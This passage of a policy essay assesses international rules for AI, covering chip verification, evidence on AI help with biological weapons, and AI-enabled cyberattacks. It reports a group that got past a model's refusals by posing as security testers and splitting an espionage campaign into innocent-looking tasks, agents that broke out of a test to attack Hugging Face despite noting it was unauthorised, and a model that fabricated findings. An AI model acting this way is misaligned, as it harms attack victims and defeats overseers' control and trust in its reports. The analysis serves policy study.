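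Chemical and biological weapons are a problem for the theory. They get the same two ratings, so the ratings can't explain why Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone, or why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. War on the Rocks attributes the failure of the biological inspection talks partly to ordinary politics, including quarrels over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. A technology's physical nature affects how hard it is to reach an agreement, but doesn't determine whether states reach one.

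### AI chips and AI software

Advanced AI chips share some of the qualities that made battleships easy to limit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and that three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow every new AI chip from production to a registered data centre.

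Finding chips that are already in use is harder. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The model treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would require states to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s, including many too small for satellites to spot reliably. For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for hidden data centres.

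Counting chips reveals much less than checking what they compute. As War on the Rocks notes, the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a company has trained a prohibited model might therefore have to look at work that its government keeps secret, which is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. An AI equivalent of the missile factory's sensor would confirm that a chip had done nothing prohibited without revealing what it had done. Researchers have proposed several such mechanisms, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that current chips have limited security features, so it proposes gathering the chips at declared sites where inspectors can monitor them.

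A limit on the number or location of chips might therefore be about as easy to verify as a naval treaty, at least for chips not yet made. A limit on how people use the chips would require inspections more like those Britain refused between the wars, for fear of revealing how run-down its defences were.

AI software is harder still. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes and hide on a few disks. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look just like civilian AI from the outside, and they expect states to refuse the access to its inner workings needed to tell them apart. They put military AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles "insurmountable".

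Assuming that all AI is controllable makes this worse, because an inspector could then understand a model perfectly and still not know whether its owner planned to break a rule. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that a cheat makes only modest progress before the other side can react. This is reasonable for a fleet or a uranium plant, but it may be false for a government that already has a capable model and only has to give it new instructions.

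Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states with such technologies should regulate behaviour instead of possession. A state may be able to observe a cyberattack on a hospital even if it can't inspect the software behind it. The blinding laser protocol similarly prohibits use and transfer but allows ownership. The disadvantage is that nobody can respond until the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a disabled bank but is much less so for a released pathogen.

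### Whether states ban only what they don't value

A sceptic can argue that the successful treaties worked because states give up only weapons they don't need. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the idea that hostile states would limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the United States, China and others are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. On this view, states will accept only unimportant limits on AI.

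Part of the record suggests that states give up weapons they see little need for and keep the ones they value. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, when its leaders saw little military use for them alongside nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their bombs. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states gave up landmines when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and wanted them back after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

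States have agreed to restrict weapons they valued, not only ones they had little use for. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three largest navies scrapped ships that were afloat or half built, at a time when battleships were the main measure of naval power. The INF Treaty eliminated modern missiles, many of them already deployed. The Soviet biological programme is a less encouraging example, because Moscow signed a ban on weapons it valued and then went on making them.

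A weapon's value to a state often depends on whether its rivals have it too. Britain wanted battleships largely because other navies had them, so matching reductions could leave it about as safe for less money. Coe and Vaynman's theory allows for this. With a higher $G$, the rival needs a better chance of catching a cheat, but if inspections revealed no military secrets, the two states could always find a level of inspection good enough for a deal.

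A narrower version of the objection seems right to me, namely that states resist limits that would cost them a lead they expect to keep. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage over a rival as a reason for negotiating, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the American approach to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The leading AI powers may therefore prefer rules that keep weaker states out to rules that restrain themselves. But this is a prediction about which rules governments will accept, and a rule can be worth having even if a government that would benefit from it refuses to sign.

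Lamberth and Scharre (2023) call arms control the exception when nations compete to develop weapons. The treaties that exist therefore probably cover the easier cases, which makes history a poor guide to the odds of success. Lamberth and Scharre also point to informal and even unspoken agreements that have worked, so a limit's success doesn't show that it had to be legally binding.

### Whether a general-purpose technology is different

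According to Vaynman and Volpe, every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. This weighs against another objection, that treaties limit weapons while AI is more like electricity. Ships, aircraft and explosives are used throughout the economy, and states have agreed to limit their military forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a general-purpose industry by prohibiting certain uses of chemicals rather than the chemicals themselves. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The convention allows factories to produce it for plastics but bans producing it to fill shells.

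None of these treaties limited the civilian technology itself. The Washington treaty, for example, limited battleships but not merchant shipbuilding. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s could have made limits on armies easier to check by prohibiting all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Any motor vehicle would then have been evidence of cheating, but civilians would have lost the use of them. A general cap on advanced AI would have some of the same appeal and the same drawback. Limits on computer chips have no close precedent either. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components such as microprocessors from their cases, and they say that no international agreement has limited the technologies they excluded.

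History therefore supports banning particular uses of AI more than it supports capping AI in general, though an inspector would struggle to see a model's intended use. Bans are easier to enforce where the use leaves traces outside the computer. A government that asks an obedient AI to design a nerve agent still needs precursor chemicals and a plant to make it in, and inspectors already know how to look for those.

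## Keeping AI help with biological weapons from spreading

A contagious disease can travel far beyond the people an attacker meant to harm, so one successful biological attack could endanger every country. Obedient AI would not remove this danger, and might increase it. The argument for a binding rule has three premises:

1. AI that does what it is told can increase the number of people able to start an epidemic.
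2. Epidemics cross borders.
3. Someone looking for help needs only one lax source, such as a model without safeguards or a company that sells DNA without checking its customers.

If all three are true, each country's safety depends partly on what other countries allow, which is a reason for common duties. Those duties would aim for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states, groups or people.

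The first premise, a claim about uplift, is the doubtful one. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using AI instead of other available tools, such as a search engine. Biological attacks are very rare. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, explained in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the necessary expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will give that expertise to people who have only the motive.

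### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The largest public test of this fear is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of the participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

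Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in keeping human cells alive in culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but even this fell just short of statistical significance. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a more than doubled chance of success.

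So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The final success rates, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, therefore don't show that AI is useless to a novice.

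Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an amateur who gets AI help with some steps still has almost no chance of success. If an attack requires seven steps in a row and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 0.8% chance. Raising one step's chance to 71%, an uplift factor of 1.42, raises the total only to 1.1%.

But by the same arithmetic, if AI gave that uplift at all seven steps, the chain would work about 9% of the time, almost twelve times as often as before. The trial is evidence against so large an effect from 2025 models. An uplift of 1.42 compounded over the three core tasks would be about 2.9, but the trial's estimate for the three together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

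### Why tests of knowledge look more alarming

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

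The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a virology troubleshooting test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%.

So novices fail to get much of the information a model could give them, which probably explains part of the gap between the two kinds of test. Experts write exam questions with the right technical terms and relevant facts, while a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask and can't tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, and people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

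How quickly the gap will close depends on what caused it. If the novices failed mainly because they lacked practical laboratory skills, better models will help only a little. But the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND have since analysed the trial's transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to the news digest Homeland Security Newswire. If that advice held the novices back, a more accurate model could help people no more skilled than the 2025 participants. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

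### What AI companies conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

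In June 2026 Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged it just short of CB-2. The most worrying evidence came from a defensive exercise in which biologists paired with AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders thought the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a hypothetical attack, but every plan had critical gaps.

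Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same classification in September. This time the specialists did slightly better at the rice exercise, although the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Biologists who tested the model for dangerous help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as having CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed assessment Anthropic explains that it assumes this as a precaution because it's hard to be sure.

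OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it began to treat its most capable models as "High" in biology, its level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of such help. These ratings show that the companies can't rule out the danger, not that they have measured it. The companies also evaluate their own products, mostly with a handful of testers and no laboratory work. An outside review by MCNAIR pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 decision depended on human-intensive evaluations.

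The evidence suggests that 2025 models gave complete beginners modest help at most, and that 2026 models save trained people a lot of time on paper. If so, the first people to become more dangerous will be those who already know some biology. They are far fewer than chatbot users, but they were already more likely to succeed.

### What a binding rule could require

A treaty, or a binding Security Council resolution, could oblige states to impose four main duties on companies:

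| Duty | What it would make harder | How other states could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put safeguards on models with dangerous biological abilities | Getting help from a commercial model | Buy access and test the model |
| Protect model weights from theft | Running a stolen model without safeguards | Inspect security, which exposes secrets |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Obtaining dangerous genetic material | Place test orders |
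| Report serious attempts at misuse | Moving to another supplier after a refusal | Compare reports, though silence proves little |

The first duty would have to specify how well safeguards must work, because most leading companies already have some. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports similar complaints from biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman described a chatbot that gave him dangerous advice he hadn't asked for. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm.

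Anthropic's approach shows what stronger safeguards might look like. Classifiers on the version of Mythos 5 that it sells to the public detect requests for advanced biological research and block them or pass them to a less capable model. Vetted scientists can apply for fuller access. These restrictions burden researchers who have good reasons to ask, and some scientists quoted by SFist fear that tighter limits will slow drug discovery.

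A rule that covered only the largest models would also miss some specialised ones. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that a fairly small model trained on genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria, which is useful for medicine, and that similar tools could design toxins.

All of these safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. (With an open-weight model, nobody needs to steal anything.)

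DNA screening applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. The seller compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and Homeland Security Newswire reported that they drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. American rules can't stop a customer from ordering from a careless company abroad, so a screening requirement is much more effective if it is international.

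AI may also help people get around the screening. In Anthropic's test of this, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention already covers

States have already accepted some of this in general terms. The Biological Weapons Convention's ban applies whatever method a state uses, so a government that asked an obedient model to design a biological weapon would break the convention, even though the text doesn't mention AI. Each party must also prohibit and prevent such work by anyone on its territory. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged all UN members, including those outside the convention, to ban non-state groups from having biological weapons and to control related materials.

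The convention's duty to "prevent" is arguably a binding rule already, but it leaves unclear whether a government must make AI companies install safeguards or DNA companies check their orders. A new agreement could make this clear. It would need careful wording, because the convention's members also promised each other the fullest possible exchange of biology for peaceful purposes, and poorer countries might see limits on biological AI as a breach of that promise.

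The convention's greater weakness is still its lack of inspections. In December 2022 its members created a working group to recommend improvements. *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, a US government statement published by EIN Presswire, lists compliance and verification among the group's subjects. The group has not yet given the convention a verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

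In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He didn't explain how it would work. AI could plausibly compare a government's declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and flag suspicious sites. But people would still have to inspect those sites, and other governments would have to trust the system, which would be difficult if a rival had built it. Even a perfect system would be aimed mainly at state programmes, and would do little to stop a small group from using a chatbot to help make a weapon.

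### Building resilience instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as the main answer to misuse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limits on who can have capable AI are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few gatekeepers, whose failure would be serious. They would rather societies build resilience, the ability to prevent or absorb harm even when attackers have good tools. For epidemics, this approach favours vaccines, early detection and checks on the sale of dangerous materials. These measures also protect against natural outbreaks and attackers who don't use AI.

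Resilience can make a rule on AI less valuable. In the invented example given earlier, a narrow rule cost 2 and halved a 5% chance of losing 100. If better vaccines and detection cut the loss below 80, that rule would no longer be worth its cost.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up, because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who argues for faster AI development.) Their argument is more persuasive for the next few years than for the long run. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to pass trials and reach billions of people. Over decades, though, monitoring and faster manufacturing might reduce the attacker's advantage.

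Resilience also depends on international agreement. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but postponed the part under which countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens in return for access to the resulting vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want anonymous access to the genetic data, which would leave poorer countries with no guarantee of getting vaccines made from it. Anonymous access would also make it harder to know who has obtained the sequence of a dangerous virus. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that states still had no deal after nine rounds of talks and now hope to finish by May 2027.

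The two approaches overlap on DNA screening, which limits proliferation and also defends against attackers whatever AI they used. They disagree mainly about restricting the models. RAND recommends several layers of safeguards, including limiting access, screening materials and detecting misuse, because no single safeguard can stop everyone. This seems right while nobody knows how quickly AI will get better at laboratory work or how quickly vaccines will improve.

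### Whether such a rule could be enforced

Deliberate epidemics clearly meet the first two of the five conditions for a binding rule, because the harm remains possible even if AI is controllable, and it crosses borders. It is less certain that they meet the third, that separate or voluntary action isn't enough, because some governments have acted alone. Britain, for example, has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that competition leads governments that fear losing the AI race to drop safeguards such as order screening and model evaluations. Even a government that resists this pressure can't make a foreign company screen its customers.

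The case is weakest on the fourth condition, that an enforceable rule can reduce the harm. Screening DNA orders comes closest to meeting it, because the companies sell a physical product and anyone can test their screening. But an optimist about alignment can accept a treaty on DNA sales and still oppose one on AI, so screening alone doesn't show that the world needs a binding AI rule.

The duties on AI developers are harder to enforce. A foreign government can test the safeguards on models sold to the public and complain if they fail, but it can't test models that a company or an army keeps to itself. It may also learn that a company's security was poor only after a thief has copied the weights, when no penalty can get them back. An AI rule against biological misuse would therefore do more to stop people who depend on commercial models than to stop states that have their own.

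## AI-enabled cyberattacks and rules between states

AI has already helped people break into real computer systems, whereas the biological case depends on tests and forecasts because no known epidemic has begun with a chatbot's help. AI agents have also broken into systems without being told to, and discussions of AI and hacking often mix these incidents with attacks by people using AI.

In a directed attack, people use AI to break into computers they have chosen. In an unauthorised intrusion, AI agents break in without anyone's instruction. Only directed attacks would continue if all AI were controllable, so only they can justify a rule without assuming that alignment is hard.

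### A spying campaign and a test that went wrong

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that some of its customers were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A human had to approve each move to break in and the final theft of data. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

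Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. If staff time limits how many operations such a group can run, the same staff could run five to ten times as many.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to be security professionals testing defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. The same deception could also work on a perfectly controllable model, because it can follow its developer's ban only as far as it can detect what a customer is doing. A group with its own copy of the model could use it for attacks without this deception.

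More controllable AI would also help the attackers. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. They could have attacked faster with a more reliable agent.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a security test. The test was supposed to keep them off the internet. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

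Controllable agents would have stayed within the terms of the test, but the incident suggests what similar agents could do for someone who wanted to attack Hugging Face.

### How good AI is at hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The main test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish the test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

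AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulation that no model had completed before. This result is relevant to power grids because Cooling Tower includes the type of computer that controls industrial equipment.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied growth from a factor of 2.8 per year to 5.9. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

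Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI can't tell whether a faster trend has begun. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" hacking level on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), agrees that Astra consistently finds and exploits serious flaws, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

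AISI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones, because they had no security staff fighting back and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. So the evidence of danger is strong for badly defended systems and much weaker for well-defended ones. But an attacker who can try hundreds of hospitals could still break into some of them with a method that doesn't always work.

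### What the existing rules leave open

Under the eleven voluntary UN norms of 2015, states should not attack critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. They should also respond to requests for help and report software vulnerabilities responsibly. Talks on how the right of self-defence and the laws of war apply to cyberspace deadlocked in 2017. A permanent UN mechanism has since taken over the discussions, but The Indian Express notes that this mechanism is also non-binding.

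AI makes the word "knowingly" in the norm a bigger loophole. GTG-1002 used a model from Anthropic, an American company, and the US government presumably knew nothing about this until Anthropic found out. A state can comply with the norm while models run by companies on its territory do most of the work in other people's attacks without the companies' knowledge.

Once in force, the UN Convention against Cybercrime will bind its parties to criminalize hacking, online fraud and ransomware attacks, preserve electronic evidence quickly when another party asks, and keep a contact point open around the clock. By November 2026 it had 95 signatories but only three ratifications, according to Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026). It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

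The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Britain and the European Union among the signatories, and Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention. The United States didn't sign when the convention opened in October 2025 and told The Record that it was still reviewing the text. The database still did not list it as a signatory at the end of September 2026. The United States is party to an older treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which had 82 parties in June 2026, but China and Russia are not.

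Neither treaty needs a chapter on AI to cover criminals who use it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, point out that the UN convention's wording is technologically neutral, so committing an existing offence with AI doesn't make it a new offence. China and Russia have proposed a protocol with additional offences, some of which involve AI. Britain wants states to show first that neither the convention nor any other international framework already deals with the problem. That is hard to show for ordinary hacking. If AI leads to five times as many ransomware attacks, police will need more staff and faster cooperation, but the existing offences will still apply.

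The larger gap is that these treaties deal with criminals. They depend on governments to investigate and prosecute, and no government is likely to prosecute hackers who work for it. Another problem is speed, since an AI agent can empty a database in an afternoon. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) notes that getting evidence from abroad can take months or years under older arrangements.

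### Duties that states could take on

The simplest new duty would be a binding ban on disabling another country's hospitals or power grid in peacetime. The laws of war already protect hospitals during armed conflict, and a destructive enough cyberattack may violate the UN Charter's ban on force, but states disagree about how destructive it must be. A specific ban would settle the question for these targets. Nobody would have to inspect any AI to detect a violation, because hospital staff would notice when their computers stopped working. The ban would be harder to apply to an intruder who is inside a power company's network but hasn't damaged anything. The intruder could be spying or preparing an attack, and with an obedient AI agent already inside, switching from spying to attacking might take a single instruction.

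States could also replace the ban on "knowingly" allowing attacks from their territory with a duty to take reasonable care to prevent them. A government with leading AI companies would then have to make them watch for hacking, keep records and respond to foreign requests. Anthropic did some of this without a treaty when it spent ten days banning accounts as it identified them, warning victims and working with the authorities. A rule could require the same of less careful companies. This is the most AI-specific of the duties that seem workable. A victim would have to prove only that a company or its government ignored clear signs of an attack, not who ordered it. But the duty would expose customers' private work to monitoring, and it wouldn't cover anyone who runs a model on their own machines.

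A stricter agreement would keep the most capable models from unvetted customers. Such limits can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face began to investigate the July intrusion, the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The limits may also not last long. GPT-5.5 soon reached about the same level as Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so developers can't easily leave it out.

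The last candidate is a duty to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to whoever can fix them. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret so that they can use it, and no inspector can find out what flaws an agency knows about. But AI may give states their own reason to report flaws, by making rivals more likely to find them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping a flaw secret is worth 10 to a state, and that it would lose 40 if a rival found the same flaw and used it first. Secrecy is worthwhile only while the chance of this is below 25%. If AI raises the chance from 10% to 50%, the state should report the flaw even without a treaty. A binding duty might therefore make little difference, because states would report flaws anyway when it was in their interest, and the duty would be hardest to enforce when it wasn't.

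Independent researchers also find flaws, sometimes by getting into systems without permission. Microsoft warned the drafters of the UN convention that its ban on unauthorised access risked "criminalizing practices that secure the digital ecosystem", as TechCentral.ie reported. A treaty that asked people to report flaws would need to protect those who look for them in good faith.

### Attribution and the appeal of spying

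A ban on attacking hospitals does little if nobody can identify the attacker. An attack is worthwhile when

$$G-k>aF$$

where $G$ is the attacker's gain, $k$ is the cost of the attack, $a$ is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, and $F$ is the penalty that follows. Suppose the gain is 10, the cost is 6 and the penalty is 20. A 20% chance of identification is then enough to deter the attack. If AI cuts the cost to 1, the chance has to be 45%. Cheaper attacks therefore call for better attribution or harsher penalties.

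When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible or which model they had used. OpenAI made the connection through its own investigation on 20 July and announced it the next day, whereas a hostile government would have kept quiet. Companies that host models can help trace attacks by keeping records. Anthropic used such records to trace GTG-1002's activity in detail, but there may be none when attackers run models on their own hardware. If all AI were controllable, governments at least couldn't blame an attack on a runaway agent.

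Governments would still want to spy even if every cyberattack could be attributed. International law has no general ban on espionage, and the ban on disabling hospitals and power grids wouldn't have covered GTG-1002's campaign, which stole information and, as far as anyone has reported, disabled nothing. States that benefit from such campaigns are unlikely to outlaw them. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) cites the UN cybercrime convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate when they see a benefit. But the convention is a weak precedent for limits on governments, because it mostly commits them to pursuing criminals.

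A peacetime ban on cyberattacks against hospitals has better prospects than one covering power grids. Few governments gain much from attacking hospitals, but an army may want to be able to switch off an enemy's electricity in a war, and may break into the grid's computers years ahead to prepare.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

A sceptic can also argue that AI will make computers safer, so rules that slow its spread would backfire. A software company can have AI search its code for flaws before release, and one repair protects every customer who installs the software. AI also speeds up the response to attacks. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Anthropic justifies releasing capable models partly by arguing that defenders need them.

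This argument is strongest for organisations that install repairs quickly. Many hospitals run old equipment that they can't easily update, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. If defenders get a new model three months before attackers do, the head start protects only those who can fix their systems in that time. The head start may also be getting shorter. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months, and it has since found that the gap is smaller.

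The defenders' advantage also depends on someone withholding the model from everyone else for a while, so it supports temporary limits on access rather than no limits. Developers can give defenders this head start voluntarily, but it ends if a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone. An international rule could prevent such a release, if governments could agree on which defenders get early access and when the restriction ends.

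### Comparison with biological attacks

The two dangers look rather different when set against the five conditions for a binding rule:

| Condition | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harm survives controllable AI | Yes, but the evidence of AI's help comes from tests | Yes, and there are real cases |
| It crosses borders | Yes, by contagion | Yes, because attackers can choose targets anywhere |
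| Separate or voluntary action doesn't prevent it | Mostly true, since one careless supplier can endanger everyone | Partly true, since countries can repair their own systems |
| An enforceable rule can reduce it | Most plausible for DNA sales | Most plausible for visible attacks and for companies that host models |
| The reduction outweighs the costs | Attacks are rare, but one could kill millions | Attacks are common and usually do less damage, and limits on AI also hinder defenders |

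Cyberattacks have no physical bottleneck like the purchase of DNA, which makes them harder to stop in advance. The tool and the target are both software, so attackers don't have to order anything from a supplier who might ask questions.

Governments can enforce cyber rules after an attack, whereas enforcement after a pathogen's release would come too late. A rule that deterred three in ten attacks on hospitals would be worth having, and each attack that still happened would give states evidence and a chance to respond. The cyber case is therefore a stronger argument for rules about what states do and what they tolerate on their territory, while the biological case is a stronger argument for controls on who gets dangerous capabilities.

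## Why misuse rules might need every country

The argument about biological weapons depends on the assumption that an attacker needs only one careless supplier. If so, a rule against misuse may have to cover every country that has dangerous models, and voluntary action is unlikely to achieve that. Whether one supplier is enough depends on how different countries' efforts to prevent misuse combine.

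### Three ways that protection can combine

Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it, including people who did nothing to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three kinds. If $x_i$ is the effort of country $i$ and $X$ is the protection everyone gets, then $X$ can be the sum, the maximum or the minimum of the efforts:

$$X=\sum_i x_i \qquad\qquad X=\max_i x_i \qquad\qquad X=\min_i x_i$$

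Efforts to protect against AI misuse combine in three ways. Police work against ransomware gangs roughly adds up across countries. If one company finds and repairs a flaw in software that everyone uses, the best effort protects everybody. Criminals need only one copy of a dangerous model, so keeping it from them is closer to a weakest-link good, in which the least effective contributor sets the level of protection for everyone.

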